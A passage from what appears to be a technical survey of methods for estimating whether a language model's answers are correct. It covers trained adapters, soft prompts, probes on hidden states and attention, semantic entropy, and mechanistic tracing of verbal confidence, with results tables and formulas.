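The researchers trained the estimators on about 20,000 examples from 16 datasets, using six models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. They tested the estimators on MMLU, in its usual multiple-choice form and in an open-ended form without the options. The frozen probe beat the untrained baselines on multiple choice. On open-ended questions, good performance required changing the model's features, and LoRA + Prompt did best. Even when trained only on multiple choice, LoRA + Prompt did better on open-ended questions than a probe trained on open-ended ones.

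Around 1,000 graded examples were almost as useful as 20,000. Calibration depended heavily on a penalty that kept the adapted model's predictions for the answer's tokens close to the original model's. Adding the penalty lowered average ECE from 0.299 to 0.108 but hardly changed AUROC, which went from 0.702 to 0.716.

Kapoor and colleagues then examined what the estimator had learned. They kept the correct-or-incorrect labels but replaced the model's answers in the training data with wrong options, so the estimator could learn only which questions the model tends to get wrong. This estimator did about as well as the frozen probe, but much worse than LoRA + Prompt trained on the real answers. LoRA + Prompt had therefore learned something about the match between question and answer, while the probe's score could be explained by the questions alone.

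Classifiers built on general-purpose sentence embeddings, vectors that a separate model computes from the text, performed about as well as the frozen probe. Mistral 7B also predicted LLaMA-2 7B's correctness better than LLaMA-2 7B predicted its own. A good score for a trained estimator therefore does not show that it uses information only the model itself has.

Kapoor and colleagues also tested LoRA + Prompt on 62 easy programming problems, although the training data contained no programming. For Mistral 7B, AUROC rose from 0.662 with an untrained true-or-false prompt to 0.851, and ECE fell from 0.702 to 0.214. For the two other models, AUROC rose but ECE got slightly worse. LLaMA-2 7B's AUROC gain, from 0.569 to 0.800, means very little because the model solved only two problems (3.2%).

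### Training only the prompt

ASPIRE, the method Chen, Yoon and colleagues propose, leaves all the weights unchanged. It trains two soft prompts, each a sequence of 50 vectors that enter the model in the same way as the vectors of ordinary tokens. Training has three steps:

1. The first soft prompt goes with the question, and training adjusts it to improve the model's answers.
2. With that prompt in place, the model generates ten high-probability answers to each training question. A program labels them by their similarity to the reference answer.
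3. The second soft prompt goes after the answer. Training adjusts it so that the model follows a right answer with the word "correct" and a wrong one with "wrong".

Tokens attend only to earlier tokens, so the second prompt cannot affect the answer it is used to judge. The first prompt raised the accuracy of OPT-2.7B on TriviaQA from 21% to 29%, so ASPIRE evaluates the answers of an adapted model even though the weights are frozen.

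The final score combines the learned judgement with the likelihood of the answer:

$$g = 0.75\,\log f_{\text{norm}} + 0.25\,\log P(\text{correct}).$$

Here $f_{\text{norm}}$ is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, and $P(\text{correct})$ is the probability of "correct" divided by the combined probability of the two words. The table gives AUROCs for the adapted OPT-2.7B. CoQA and SQuAD questions are about a passage in the prompt, while TriviaQA questions rely on the model's memory.

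| Estimate | CoQA | TriviaQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained P(True) | 0.510 | 0.563 | 0.495 |
| Answer likelihood alone | 0.742 | 0.817 | 0.757 |
| Learned judgement alone | 0.761 | 0.764 | 0.795 |
| Likelihood and judgement combined | 0.803 | 0.844 | 0.826 |

Training fifty vectors, without changing the unembedding, improved the model's judgement of its answers from chance level to a useful level. On TriviaQA, though, the learned judgement was still worse than the answer's likelihood, which requires no self-evaluation training. Combining the two estimates worked best on all three datasets, so they must contain partly different information.

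Chen, Yoon and colleagues trained ASPIRE on 50,000 questions per dataset. When they used 1,000, its AUROC on CoQA fell to 0.670. The largest model they tuned had 2.7 billion parameters, so these results provide little evidence of how much ASPIRE would help larger models.

### Leaving the model frozen

The weak results of Kapoor and colleagues' probe could mean that a frozen model contains little usable information about correctness, or that a small probe misses most of it. Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025), in *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, give evidence for the second explanation. Their system, Gnosis, changes neither the weights nor the prompt. It reads what the model computed while answering:

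1. The model writes its answer as usual. Gnosis takes the final hidden state at every token of the question and answer. It also takes attention maps, tables that record how much each token drew on every other. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel, and each produces its own map.
2. Gnosis compresses these inputs to a fixed size, whatever the length of the answer. The hidden states become a sequence of 192 positions, and each attention map becomes a grid of 256 by 256. It uses the maps from one layer in every five.
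3. One encoder looks for patterns among neighbouring hidden states at several scales. It then summarises the whole sequence in a single vector, $z_{\text{hid}}$.
4. A second encoder describes each attention map with a small image-recognition network and some fixed statistics, such as how widely the attention is spread. It combines the descriptions across layers and attention heads into another vector, $z_{\text{attn}}$.
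5. A small gated network turns the two vectors into a probability:

$$\hat p = \sigma\big(\text{GatedMLP}([z_{\text{hid}};\, z_{\text{attn}}])\big).$$

The gating lets the weight on each vector vary from answer to answer. The added components have about 5 million parameters in total. Ghasemabadi and Niu trained them with cross-entropy on answers to roughly 14,000 mathematics problems and 40,000 trivia questions. A program labelled each answer by comparing it with the known one. For their largest model, GPT-OSS-20B, generating the data and training took about 12 hours on two A100 processors and cost around $25.

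Gnosis as a whole is not an output-layer estimator, because only its hidden states come from the output layer, while its attention maps come from layers throughout the network. Ghasemabadi and Niu also trained versions with only one type of input, which helps show how much each type contributes. The table below gives AUROCs for Qwen3-1.7B, with an earlier type of probe in the first row.

| Input | Mathematics | TriviaQA | MMLU-Pro |
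|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the final answer token | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Final-layer hidden states, all positions | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Attention maps | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Both (Gnosis) | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

Using the output layer alone gave most of the improvement over the single-token probe, and on TriviaQA, adding the attention maps did not improve AUROC. But reading more positions isn't enough by itself. Averaging the final hidden states and passing the result to a simple network gave an AUROC of only 0.82 on mathematics, so the order and local patterns of the states matter.

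This makes it unclear how much of the weakness of Kapoor and colleagues' probe came from freezing the model. Their adapters beat a small probe on the same data, but that does not show that adapters would beat a head that reads the whole answer, and Ghasemabadi and Niu did not test adapters.

#### Baselines and costs

Ghasemabadi and Niu compared Gnosis with token-probability scores, two 8-billion-parameter reward models (separate models trained to score answers) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro acting as a judge. Gnosis's AUROC, averaged over the models that wrote the answers, was higher than that of the reward models and Gemini in all three domains. However, Gemini scored higher on Qwen3-1.7B's answers to TriviaQA (0.90 to 0.87) and on GPT-OSS-20B's answers to both mathematics (0.92 to 0.85) and MMLU-Pro (0.78 to 0.75).

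The comparison favours Gnosis in one respect, because it was trained on graded answers from the model it was judging, including answers to TriviaQA questions, while the external judges were not. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, is a fairer test because it was not in the training data. On Qwen3-1.7B's answers to MMLU-Pro, Gnosis scored 0.80, against 0.76 for both Gemini and the better reward model.

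The mathematics scores should also be read with some caution. The test set mixes competitions of different difficulty, so an estimator can gain AUROC by recognising hard problems without checking the solution. Ghasemabadi and Niu also removed responses with no valid final answer, which made up 5–13% of the mathematics responses for most models but 36% for Qwen3-8B.

Gnosis is much faster than a reward model. It took about 25 milliseconds to score an answer of up to 12,000 tokens, while one of the 8-billion-parameter reward models took 930. With a limit of 24,000 tokens, Gnosis still took 25 milliseconds and the reward model took 2,465. Using attention maps may add overhead in practice, because a full map for 12,000 tokens has 144 million entries and fast implementations of attention usually avoid storing it. A version that reads only hidden states would avoid this overhead.

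Gnosis can also score an unfinished answer, although it was trained only on complete ones. Given the first 40% of a mathematics solution, it performed as well as the single-token probe and a reward model did with the full solution. A system could therefore stop a failing attempt early, which P(True) in its usual form does not allow.

#### Comparing solutions to the same problem

Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, use a test that removes the effect of problem difficulty. They sample several solutions to each problem and compute AUROC within that group, so an estimator that recognises only hard problems scores 0.5. Their head has about 2 million parameters and reads a frozen model's final-layer states at the end of each reasoning step. They train it on pairs of solutions to the same problem with the loss

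$$\log\big(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}\big),$$

where $s_i$ is the score of a correct solution and $s_j$ that of an incorrect one. Adding the same number to both scores leaves the loss unchanged. The head therefore learns to rank solutions, and its scores are not calibrated probabilities.

A verifier that read only the text had a within-problem AUROC of 0.519, barely above chance, and every version that read hidden states did substantially better. This is stronger evidence than Gnosis's overall AUROC that hidden states help judge the solution itself. When choosing the best of eight solutions, the head matched or beat a 55-million-parameter text-only verifier in 15 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. A specialised 7-billion-parameter verifier was still better on the harder mathematics sets.

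Li and Zhu also varied the layer that the head reads, using Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on GSM8K. The final layer was competitive, but nearby upper layers matched or beat it in several cases. A version that combined the last four layers ranked solutions best overall.

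## Estimators that read intermediate layers

Li and Zhu's results suggest that the last layer is not always the best place to read a signal about correctness. Many researchers read an earlier layer instead, usually because they think the last layer's vector mainly has to determine the next token, while an earlier one may hold the same information about correctness in a form that is easier to read.

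Using a probe on an intermediate layer requires choosing the layer, usually with labelled examples, whereas a head on the final hidden state has its layer fixed in advance. The choice of token also matters more than one might expect. These methods need access to activations throughout the network, not only at the last layer.

### Which layer

An early example is SAPLMA, a probe that Azaria and Mitchell (2023) describe in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They fed true and false statements, such as "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba", to two open models with 32 layers each and recorded the activations at the last token. For each model, they trained a separate classifier, a small network with three hidden layers, on each of layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and 32. The statements covered six topics, and they tested each classifier on a topic left out of its training data.

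They also tested the classifiers on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7B, one of the models, had generated. The table gives the classifiers' accuracies; guessing would score about 0.5.

| Layer | OPT-6.7B, prepared statements | LLaMA2-7B, prepared statements | OPT-6.7B, its own sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.652 | 0.830 | 0.557 |
| 20 | 0.710 | 0.806 | 0.603 |
| 24 | 0.689 | 0.762 | 0.613 |
| 28 | 0.651 | 0.732 | 0.636 |
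| 32 (last) | 0.645 | 0.711 | 0.619 |

On the prepared statements, the best layer beat the last one by 6 points for OPT and 12 for LLaMA2. On sentences OPT generated itself, the order of the layers nearly reversed. Layer 16 was the worst, and layer 28 beat the last layer by less than 2 points, a difference of about four sentences. Azaria and Mitchell had no explanation for the change. A self-evaluation head judges the model's own output, so the results in the last column are the most relevant here, and they give little reason to prefer the middle layers.

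The probe also needed a new threshold for the model's own sentences. It classified about 70% of them as true, although only 49% were. When the researchers used 30% of the sentences to choose a new threshold, accuracy on the rest was 0.713 for layer 28 and 0.705 for the last layer.

Newer experiments with more data locate the best layer for judging truth more precisely. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) compares probes on every layer of seven Qwen2.5 models, using 100,000 labels. The best layer was always between 64% and 80% of the way up:

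| Model size (parameters) | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best layer | 16 of 24 | 18 of 28 | 27 of 36 | 19 of 28 | 31 of 48 | 45 of 64 | 64 of 80 |
| Reduction in probe error compared with the last layer | 0.084 | 0.085 | 0.056 | 0.049 | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.018 |

The last layer was never the best, but its disadvantage was much smaller in the large models than in the small ones. This may be partly because probes on larger models have less error to remove. Either way, a result from a 1-billion-parameter model probably overstates the gain from using an earlier layer instead of the last in a 70-billion-parameter model.

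The exact choice of layer matters less than these numbers suggest. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports a broad plateau of good layers in the upper middle of the network, with a peak at layer 23. Reading layers 23 and 24 together was enough, since adding a third changed the score by less than its margin of uncertainty. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) finds that the best layer was the same before and after chat training in every model family tested. Performance fell more sharply across the later layers in the versions without chat training, so the last layer is a worse choice for those.

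The main extra work in using an intermediate layer is finding which layer to use. For a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, saving one token's vector from every layer for 10,000 questions means storing about 1.3 billion numbers. Once the layer is fixed, a linear probe reads only 4,096 numbers per answer, the same as a linear head on the last layer.

### Which token

SAPLMA reads the last token, which makes sense for a short statement. But a chat model's answer often continues after the important part, as in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...". Orgad, Toker and colleagues tested whether a probe should read "Hartford" instead in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024). They define the exact answer tokens as the tokens that, if modified, would change whether the answer is correct.

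They had four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters give free-form answers to questions from ten datasets, then trained linear probes at different positions. They chose the best layer for each position separately, so a badly chosen layer can't explain the differences. The table gives AUROCs for Mistral-7B-Instruct on trivia, Winobias (a common-sense reasoning set) and mathematics. The first row needs no probe and is included for comparison.

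| Estimate | TriviaQA | Winobias | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score among the exact answer tokens | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Moving the probe from the end of the response to the answer itself raised its score by 0.10 to 0.18 in some cases, but only from 0.81 to 0.83 for Llama3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA.

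In nearly all the models and datasets, the probes' performance varied with token position in a similar way. It was high right after the question, fell as the response went on, peaked at the exact answer tokens and rose again towards the end, though not to the same height. Orgad and colleagues interpret the early signal as information about the model's general ability to answer the question. The signal at the answer tokens must include information about the particular answer, because the probe could also choose between answers to the same question. Using it to pick one of 30 sampled answers improved accuracy on all three tasks tested. A probe at the end of the question could not do this, since it would give all 30 answers the same score.

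The difficulty is finding the answer tokens. Orgad and colleagues prompted a language model with a few examples to find them. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) uses GPT-4o, which located them with 96.6% accuracy, and drops any example where extraction failed after five attempts. A deployed system would have to score the dropped answers too. It would also need the second model, which could cost far more to run than the probe.

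Other token positions are easier to find but have their own weaknesses. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes that the last generated token is sensitive to noise from the end of the sequence, while the last prompt token can't reflect differences between sampled answers. Gnosis avoids the choice by reading every position, but needs a larger head. These trade-offs also apply at the final layer. A head there can read the exact answer tokens too, so a fair comparison of layers has to use the same token at each one.

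### Predicting disagreement instead of correctness

The probes described so far learn from answers labeled right or wrong. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) remove that requirement in *Semantic Entropy Probes*. Their probe predicts how much the model's answers would differ in meaning if it answered the same question several times.

The underlying measure is semantic entropy. The model writes ten answers at temperature 1, and a second language model groups those that mean the same thing. Two answers go into one group if each implies the other, so "Washington" and "George Washington" count as the same answer. If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, then

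$$H_{\text{SE}} = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k .$$

If six of ten answers name Washington, three name Adams and one names Jefferson, the entropy is about 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and about 2.30 if all ten differed.

Kossen and colleagues compute this number for each training question and split the results into "high" and "low" at the threshold that makes each group as uniform as possible. They then train a logistic regression to predict the label from one hidden state. The ten samples are needed only for training. In use, the model writes one answer, or none if the probe reads the last token of the question.

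The probes predicted high or low entropy with AUROCs of about 0.7 to 0.95 across models of up to 70 billion parameters. The best layer depended on answer length. Performance generally rose towards the later layers for answers of about 15 characters, but more often peaked at an intermediate layer for full sentences of about 100 characters. Kossen and colleagues suggest that the next token in a longer answer often depends on grammar or wording rather than the fact in question, and that the final layers are devoted to predicting that token. If so, the last layer's disadvantage should depend on where in the text it is read, and experiments on one-word answers would miss much of that disadvantage.

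They also repeated a version of Kadavath and colleagues' source-text test, this time checking the estimate against the model's behaviour. Adding a relevant article to TriviaQA questions raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 26% to 78% and reduced its semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates also fell, although its training data included no such articles.

These probes detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained on correctness when both were tested on familiar datasets. On a dataset left out of training, these probes had an AUROC 0.02 to 0.11 higher, depending on the model. They still did worse than drawing ten answers and measuring the disagreement directly, though they take less computation.

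Semantic entropy misses consistent errors, as does any probe that predicts it accurately, because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time has an entropy of zero. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers per trivia question and found questions on which the model repeated the same wrong answer in at least half the samples. The form of the question can also inflate a probe's score. On the biomedical set BioASQ, probes on even the early layers of Llama-2-7B predicted entropy very well, probably because the set has many yes-or-no questions, which leave little room for different meanings.

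### Asking the model and reading several layers

The logit lens reads intermediate layers without a trained probe. It applies the unembedding directly to an intermediate vector, which has the same size as the final one. It works poorly in lower layers because the unembedding is matched to the last layer. *MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from Llama3-8B in which layers 5 and 15 produce seemingly random text, while layer 25 produces words related to the topic.

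#### Internal Confidence

Chen and colleagues apply this to their yes-or-no question about whether the model can answer a query. Instead of reading P(Yes) only from the last layer at the last token, they compute it at every layer $\ell$ and token $n$, and then take a weighted average:

$$\text{IC} = \sum_n \sum_\ell w_n^{(\ell)}\, P\big(\text{Yes} \mid h_n^{(\ell)}\big).$$

They call the result Internal Confidence. Each weight combines a layer weight and a token weight, both proportional to $e^{-\alpha d^2}$, where $d$ is the distance from the last layer or the last token. They set $\alpha = 1$ for all models and datasets.

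The formula puts nearly all the layer weight on the last two layers. At distances of 0, 1 and 2, the exponentials are 1, 0.368 and 0.018, so the last layer gets 72% of the weight, the one below it 27% and the next about 1%. Token weights fall off in the same way. With these settings, Internal Confidence uses almost nothing from the middle of the network and is closer to a smoothed version of the output-layer estimate.

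The table compares P(Yes), taken from the last layer and last token, with Internal Confidence on trivia, science questions and grade-school mathematics. The values are AUROCs, with P(Yes) on the left of each arrow.

| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3, 3.8B | 0.649 → 0.647 | 0.613 → 0.607 | 0.533 → 0.539 | 0.598 → 0.598 |
| Llama-3.1, 8B | 0.554 → 0.687 | 0.584 → 0.581 | 0.526 → 0.657 | 0.555 → 0.642 |
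| Qwen2.5, 14B | 0.678 → 0.719 | 0.600 → 0.626 | 0.550 → 0.668 | 0.609 → 0.671 |

The average gain is zero for the smallest model and 0.06 to 0.09 for the other two, mostly from GSM8K and from Llama on trivia. The added layers may not account for all of the gain, because the method also adds neighbouring tokens. A plain average over all layers and tokens also beat the last layer on the two larger models, with AUROCs of 0.617 and 0.635, which suggests that earlier layers contain some useful signal.

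The gain almost disappeared on two harder question sets, SimpleQA and MuSiQue, where the same settings changed AUROC by between −0.001 and 0.020. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the last-layer P(Yes) was worse than chance for all three models, with AUROCs of 0.40 to 0.43, so the models tended to be more confident about the questions they got wrong. Chen and colleagues used 100 labelled examples to find a better centre for the weights, which was layer 9, 7 or 23 depending on the model. This raised the AUROCs to between 0.56 and 0.63 but gave up the method's main advantage of needing no labels.

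Internal Confidence is fast because it requires only one pass over the question. On GSM8K with the 14-billion-parameter model, it took 0.3 seconds per question and scored 0.668. The best method that requires a generated answer, which uses the probability of the whole answer, took 25 seconds and scored 0.685. On TriviaQA the gap in scores was wider, with Internal Confidence at 0.719 and the best answer-based method at 0.781.

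#### EAGLE

Xiao, Dou and colleagues (2025) use several layers to judge an answer that the model has already written. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs with Expectation of Aggregated Internal Belief*, they ask the model to rate the answer's likelihood of being correct from 0 to 9. Their method, EAGLE, applies the unembedding to each of the last $k$ layers at the position where the digit would appear and averages the logits. A softmax over the ten digits then gives a probability for each score, and the estimate is the expected score:

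$$z = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{\ell=L-k+1}^{L} W_U h_\ell, \qquad C = \sum_{s=0}^{9} s \cdot \text{softmax}(z)_s .$$

The residual stream makes it possible to see what this average does. Let $u_\ell$ be what layer $\ell$ adds to the stream. If one sets layer normalisation aside, averaging the logits of the last three layers is the same as applying the unembedding to

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(h_{L-2} + h_{L-1} + h_L) = h_{L-2} + \tfrac{2}{3}u_{L-1} + \tfrac{1}{3}u_L .$$

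EAGLE keeps everything in the lower layer and reduces what the last layers add. This should help if those layers push the model towards an overconfident digit.

Xiao and colleagues isolate the effect of depth more cleanly than Chen and colleagues do, because they change only the layers and keep the question, the token and the expected score the same. The table shows ECE for the last layer alone and for the average of the last several layers.

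| Model | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3 8B | 0.188 → 0.017 | 0.227 → 0.076 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.305 → 0.221 | 0.085 → 0.030 |

Calibration improved in all four cases, but Xiao and colleagues report no AUROC for this comparison, so the extra layers may have helped to separate right answers from wrong ones or may only have moved the scores closer to the average accuracy. The second possibility is hard to dismiss because on MMLU, EAGLE gave Llama3 8B an ECE of 0.004 but an AUROC of only 0.551, which is close to the result of giving every answer the same confidence. Across three datasets, the average AUROC for four models of 7 to 72 billion parameters was 0.62 to 0.71 with EAGLE and 0.55 to 0.69 with P(True).

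Xiao and colleagues train no probe, but they do tune EAGLE's settings on labelled questions from each dataset. Their comparison also lacks a baseline that uses the same questions to recalibrate the last layer's score.

Subramani and colleagues made a similar comparison for tool calls, the commands a model writes to operate other software. Their estimator, MICE, decodes a complete draft of the command from every layer and measures how similar each draft is to the final version, because a command that forms gradually may be more reliable than one that changes drastically in the last few layers. A classifier trained on 1,500 examples combines these similarities with the probability the model gave to the command. For Llama3.1-8B, that probability alone had a smoothed calibration error of 0.229. Recalibrating it reduced the error to 0.032, the same as the best version of MICE. The intermediate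 layers added nothing to calibration, but they did improve decisions about whether to execute a command when mistakes were heavily penalized. A similar recalibration might therefore achieve much of EAGLE's reduction in ECE without reading extra layers.

EAGLE's performance also depends on the wording of the self-evaluation prompt. When Xiao and colleagues asked Llama3 8B to explain its judgement before giving the digit, ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.017 to 0.136 and AUROC fell from 0.615 to 0.575. Reducing the scale to 0 and 1 lowered AUROC on GSM8K from 0.683 to 0.610. Like P(True), the method needs a second pass over the question and answer, but reading the additional layers adds little computation to that pass.

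### Reading attention instead of hidden states

Head Entropy, which Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026) present in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, uses no hidden states. It measures how widely each attention head spreads its attention. If $a_j$ is the share that goes to token $j$, the spread is

$$1 - \sum_j a_j^2 .$$

The spread of attention is 0 when all the attention goes to one token and 0.9 when ten tokens share it equally. The method averages this spread over tokens and then over all heads in the network, so no one has to choose a layer. It treats a lower average as a sign of a correct answer.

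The formula also measures how strongly the attention pattern would react to a small change in the scores behind it. Ostmeier and colleagues hypothesise that training has not settled a diffuse pattern, so an answer that relies on many such patterns is less likely to have support in the training data. They checked this on successive versions of a 1-billion-parameter model during pretraining. On the examples the model had just learned, the spread fell by an average of 0.0035 relative to other examples. This effect fits the hypothesis but is very small, and the method's test results are stronger evidence that it is useful.

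Without any training, Head Entropy had an average AUROC of 0.736 across five models and five datasets, compared with 0.685 for the next-best untrained score. It adds less than 1% to the computation needed to run the model, but it needs the attention weights, which may add the same overhead as in Gnosis. The AUROC varied widely between models. It was 0.80 to 0.82 on three Qwen3 models but 0.536 on Llama-3.1-8B, where the simple entropy of the output tokens reached 0.723.

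A trained version, which learns a separate weight for each head, averaged 0.867 on the datasets it was trained on. The middle layers contributed most to its predictions. Yet a similar classifier on the final-layer hidden states, averaged over tokens, scored 0.868.

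## How an internal confidence signal reaches the output

The close match between Ostmeier and colleagues' two classifiers suggests that information about correctness can survive to the last layer. In general, how well it survives depends on which tokens it passes through and what the last layers do to it.

### What the final hidden state can contain

Given the text and the weights, a network computes every activation with no other input. Let $H_\ell$ be the vectors at all token positions after layer $\ell$, $h_L$ the final hidden state at one position, and $c$ the correctness of the answer. The data processing inequality, a standard result of information theory, then gives

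$$I(c;\, h_L) \;\le\; I(c;\, H_\ell) \;\le\; I(c;\, \text{text}),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The final hidden state therefore can't contain more information about correctness than all the vectors of an earlier layer together.

A token's vector at a later layer can contain information that its vector at an earlier layer lacks. For example, the newline after an answer starts with the same vector whatever the answer was, so that vector has no information about whether the answer is right. Anything the newline's later vectors contain about the answer must come from other tokens, through attention. A probe on a low layer may do badly there only because attention has not yet moved the information to that position.

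The inequality also applies to the text, which contains at least as much information as any layer. A classifier powerful enough to rerun the whole model from the text could match any probe on its activations. Comparisons between layers therefore measure accessibility, or how much information a small classifier can learn to extract from limited training data. The claim that earlier layers "know more" is an empirical claim about accessibility, and it can hold for a linear probe at one token but not for a larger head that reads the whole answer.

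Sometimes the output contains nearly all of the signal but the threshold is wrong. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) examines cases where a probe judges answers better than the model's own verdict. The model's output margin already contained most of the information needed to close the gap. A constant offset, much like the constant term in P(True), accounted for most of the gap and could be corrected without access to the model's internals. The part that no correction to the output could recover was between 0.008 and 0.076 AUROC.

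A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. In *COMPASS*, Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026) could decode correctness from most attention heads, but few of those heads affected the output. When they pushed the activations of the most decodable heads towards "correct", the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on a mathematics set fell from 40.8% to 23.6%. When they chose heads by their effect on the output, accuracy on GSM8K rose by an average of 16 points across three models. Tracing a confidence signal likewise requires changing activations and checking whether the reported confidence changes.

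### From the answer to the stated confidence

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, ran such tests at Google DeepMind, mainly on Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 62 layers. The model first answered a trivia question. The researchers then gave it a prompt with the question, its answer, a newline and instructions for choosing a confidence class such as "Almost certain". The prompt ended in a colon, and the model then wrote the class. Its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

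The model might compute its confidence at the final colon, after it has read the request for a rating, or it might do so while processing the answer and retrieve the result later. The newline distinguishes these possibilities because it comes before the request, so nothing computed there can depend on the request.

Kumaran and colleagues changed the vector at one position at a time and measured the effect on the stated confidence:

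| Intervention | Newline after the answer | Final colon |
|---|---|---|
| **Steering:** add a direction that separates high-confidence from low-confidence answers | Confidence moves up or down, most at layers 21–25 | Same effect, most at layers 30–35 |
| **Patching:** corrupt the answer tokens, then restore one clean vector | Partial recovery, peaking at layer 25 | Near-complete recovery, rising sharply after layer 30 |
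| **Ablation:** replace the vector with an average over 100 trials | Partial disruption, peaking at layer 25 | Partial disruption, rising after layer 30 |
| **Swap:** insert the vector from a different question | Confidence moves towards that of the other question, peaking at layer 26 | Same effect, at later layers |

None of the four interventions had a notable effect at the token just after the newline, so not every token near the answer plays the role the newline does.

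The near-complete recovery at the colon is weak evidence by itself, because the unembedding is applied directly to that vector. The swap test is the most informative. Newline vectors from low-confidence questions lowered the rating and those from high-confidence questions raised it. These shifts exceeded the disruption from swaps between questions with similar confidence. If the newline stored the content of the answer, a vector from another question should disrupt the rating by about the same amount whatever the confidence on that question.

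The researchers then blocked attention between chosen positions to find the signal's route. They used a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, since the original prompt had more than a hundred tokens between the newline and the colon. Stopping the newline from attending to the answer changed the first token of the rating in about 20% of trials, with the largest effect around layers 22–28. Stopping the colon from attending to the newline changed that token in about 21%, with the largest effect around layers 30–36. Stopping the colon from attending to the question and answer changed it in about 10%, no more than in a control condition.

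The signal therefore goes from the answer to the newline and then to the colon. The evidence that this route exists is strong, but how much of the signal it carries is less clear. Blocking it left the first token unchanged in about four trials out of five, and with the original prompt, preventing the colon from attending to the newline had no effect. Kumaran and colleagues think that the signal also travels through the tokens in between, and they describe retrieval from the newline as the dominant mechanism rather than the only one.

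The newline played the same role with a 0–100 scale, on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and in Qwen 2.5 7B. Patching and swaps also gave evidence for this role in Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons before answering. But ablating the newline in that model had little visible effect, apparently because tokens in the reasoning also carried the confidence signal.

The best token for a self-evaluation head to read may depend on the prompt. If the prompt asks the model to judge an answer, a head on the final hidden state of the last token can use the information that attention has moved there. Without such a request, the confidence signal may be concentrated at the end of the answer or just after it.

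### What the stored signal adds to token probabilities

Kumaran and colleagues found that six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens together explained only 10% of the variance in stated confidence, which suggests that stated confidence is not just a report of those probabilities. The newline's activations at layer 40 explained 38%. Steering the token just before the answer had no effect on stated confidence, even though that token's final hidden state produces the answer's first token.

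Some researchers conclude that the model they studied makes a richer evaluation of how well an answer fits the question than token probabilities provide. That evaluation is certainly different, but it wasn't more accurate overall. The average log-probability of the answer's tokens predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for the model's stated confidence. Some of the variance in stated confidence that token probabilities don't explain may therefore have little to do with whether the answer is right.

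In the follow-up, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Gemma answered 7,227 trivia questions, judged each answer with "Y" or "N", and then answered again. It approved 98% of its correct answers but also 68% of its incorrect ones. Token probabilities predicted these verdicts with an AUROC of 0.668, and adding stated confidence raised the AUROC to 0.832. Among the incorrect answers, token probabilities were no better than chance at predicting which ones the model would reject (AUROC 0.481), while stated confidence reached 0.737.

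A linear probe on the newline at layer 30 predicted almost perfectly whether the model would approve its own answer, with an AUROC of 0.986. The best combination of token probability, stated confidence and the answer's correctness reached 0.908. The paper interprets this as evidence that the activations contain more information about the model's accuracy than its stated confidence does. But the probe was predicting approval, and the model approved two thirds of its errors. In a related analysis of the same model, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) finds that the decision to commit or abstain explained about 17 times as much variance in one probe's output as correctness explained in another's.

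The follow-up also includes a more direct test of knowledge. When the model replaced a wrong answer, the newline probe predicted whether the new answer would be right (AUROC 0.614), while the best combination of behavioural measures did no better than chance (0.475). The newline therefore contains some information about whether the model can recover the right answer, but too little to be of much practical use.

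### Changing sharpness without changing the order

At the colon, the model still has to turn the final hidden state into probabilities. The last layers can make these probabilities more or less extreme without changing how the tokens rank.

Suppose three tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Halving the logits to 1, 0.5 and 0 gives 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. Greedy decoding still picks the first token, but that token's probability has dropped from 0.67 to 0.51.

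Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) explain how a model can pass an internal confidence signal to its output using a few neurons in its last feed-forward layer, in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. These entropy neurons write large values into directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero, so the values have almost no direct effect on any logit. GPT-2 Small has about a dozen such directions in its 768-dimensional vectors.

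The effect comes from layer normalisation, which divides the vector by the standard deviation $s$ of its entries. Write the vector before normalisation as $h = r + a v$, where $v$ is a unit vector in one of the barely read directions and $r$ is perpendicular to it. If the entries average zero and the vector has $d$ of them, then

$$\text{logits} \approx \frac{W_U\, r}{s}, \qquad s^2 = \frac{\lVert r\rVert^2 + a^2}{d}.$$

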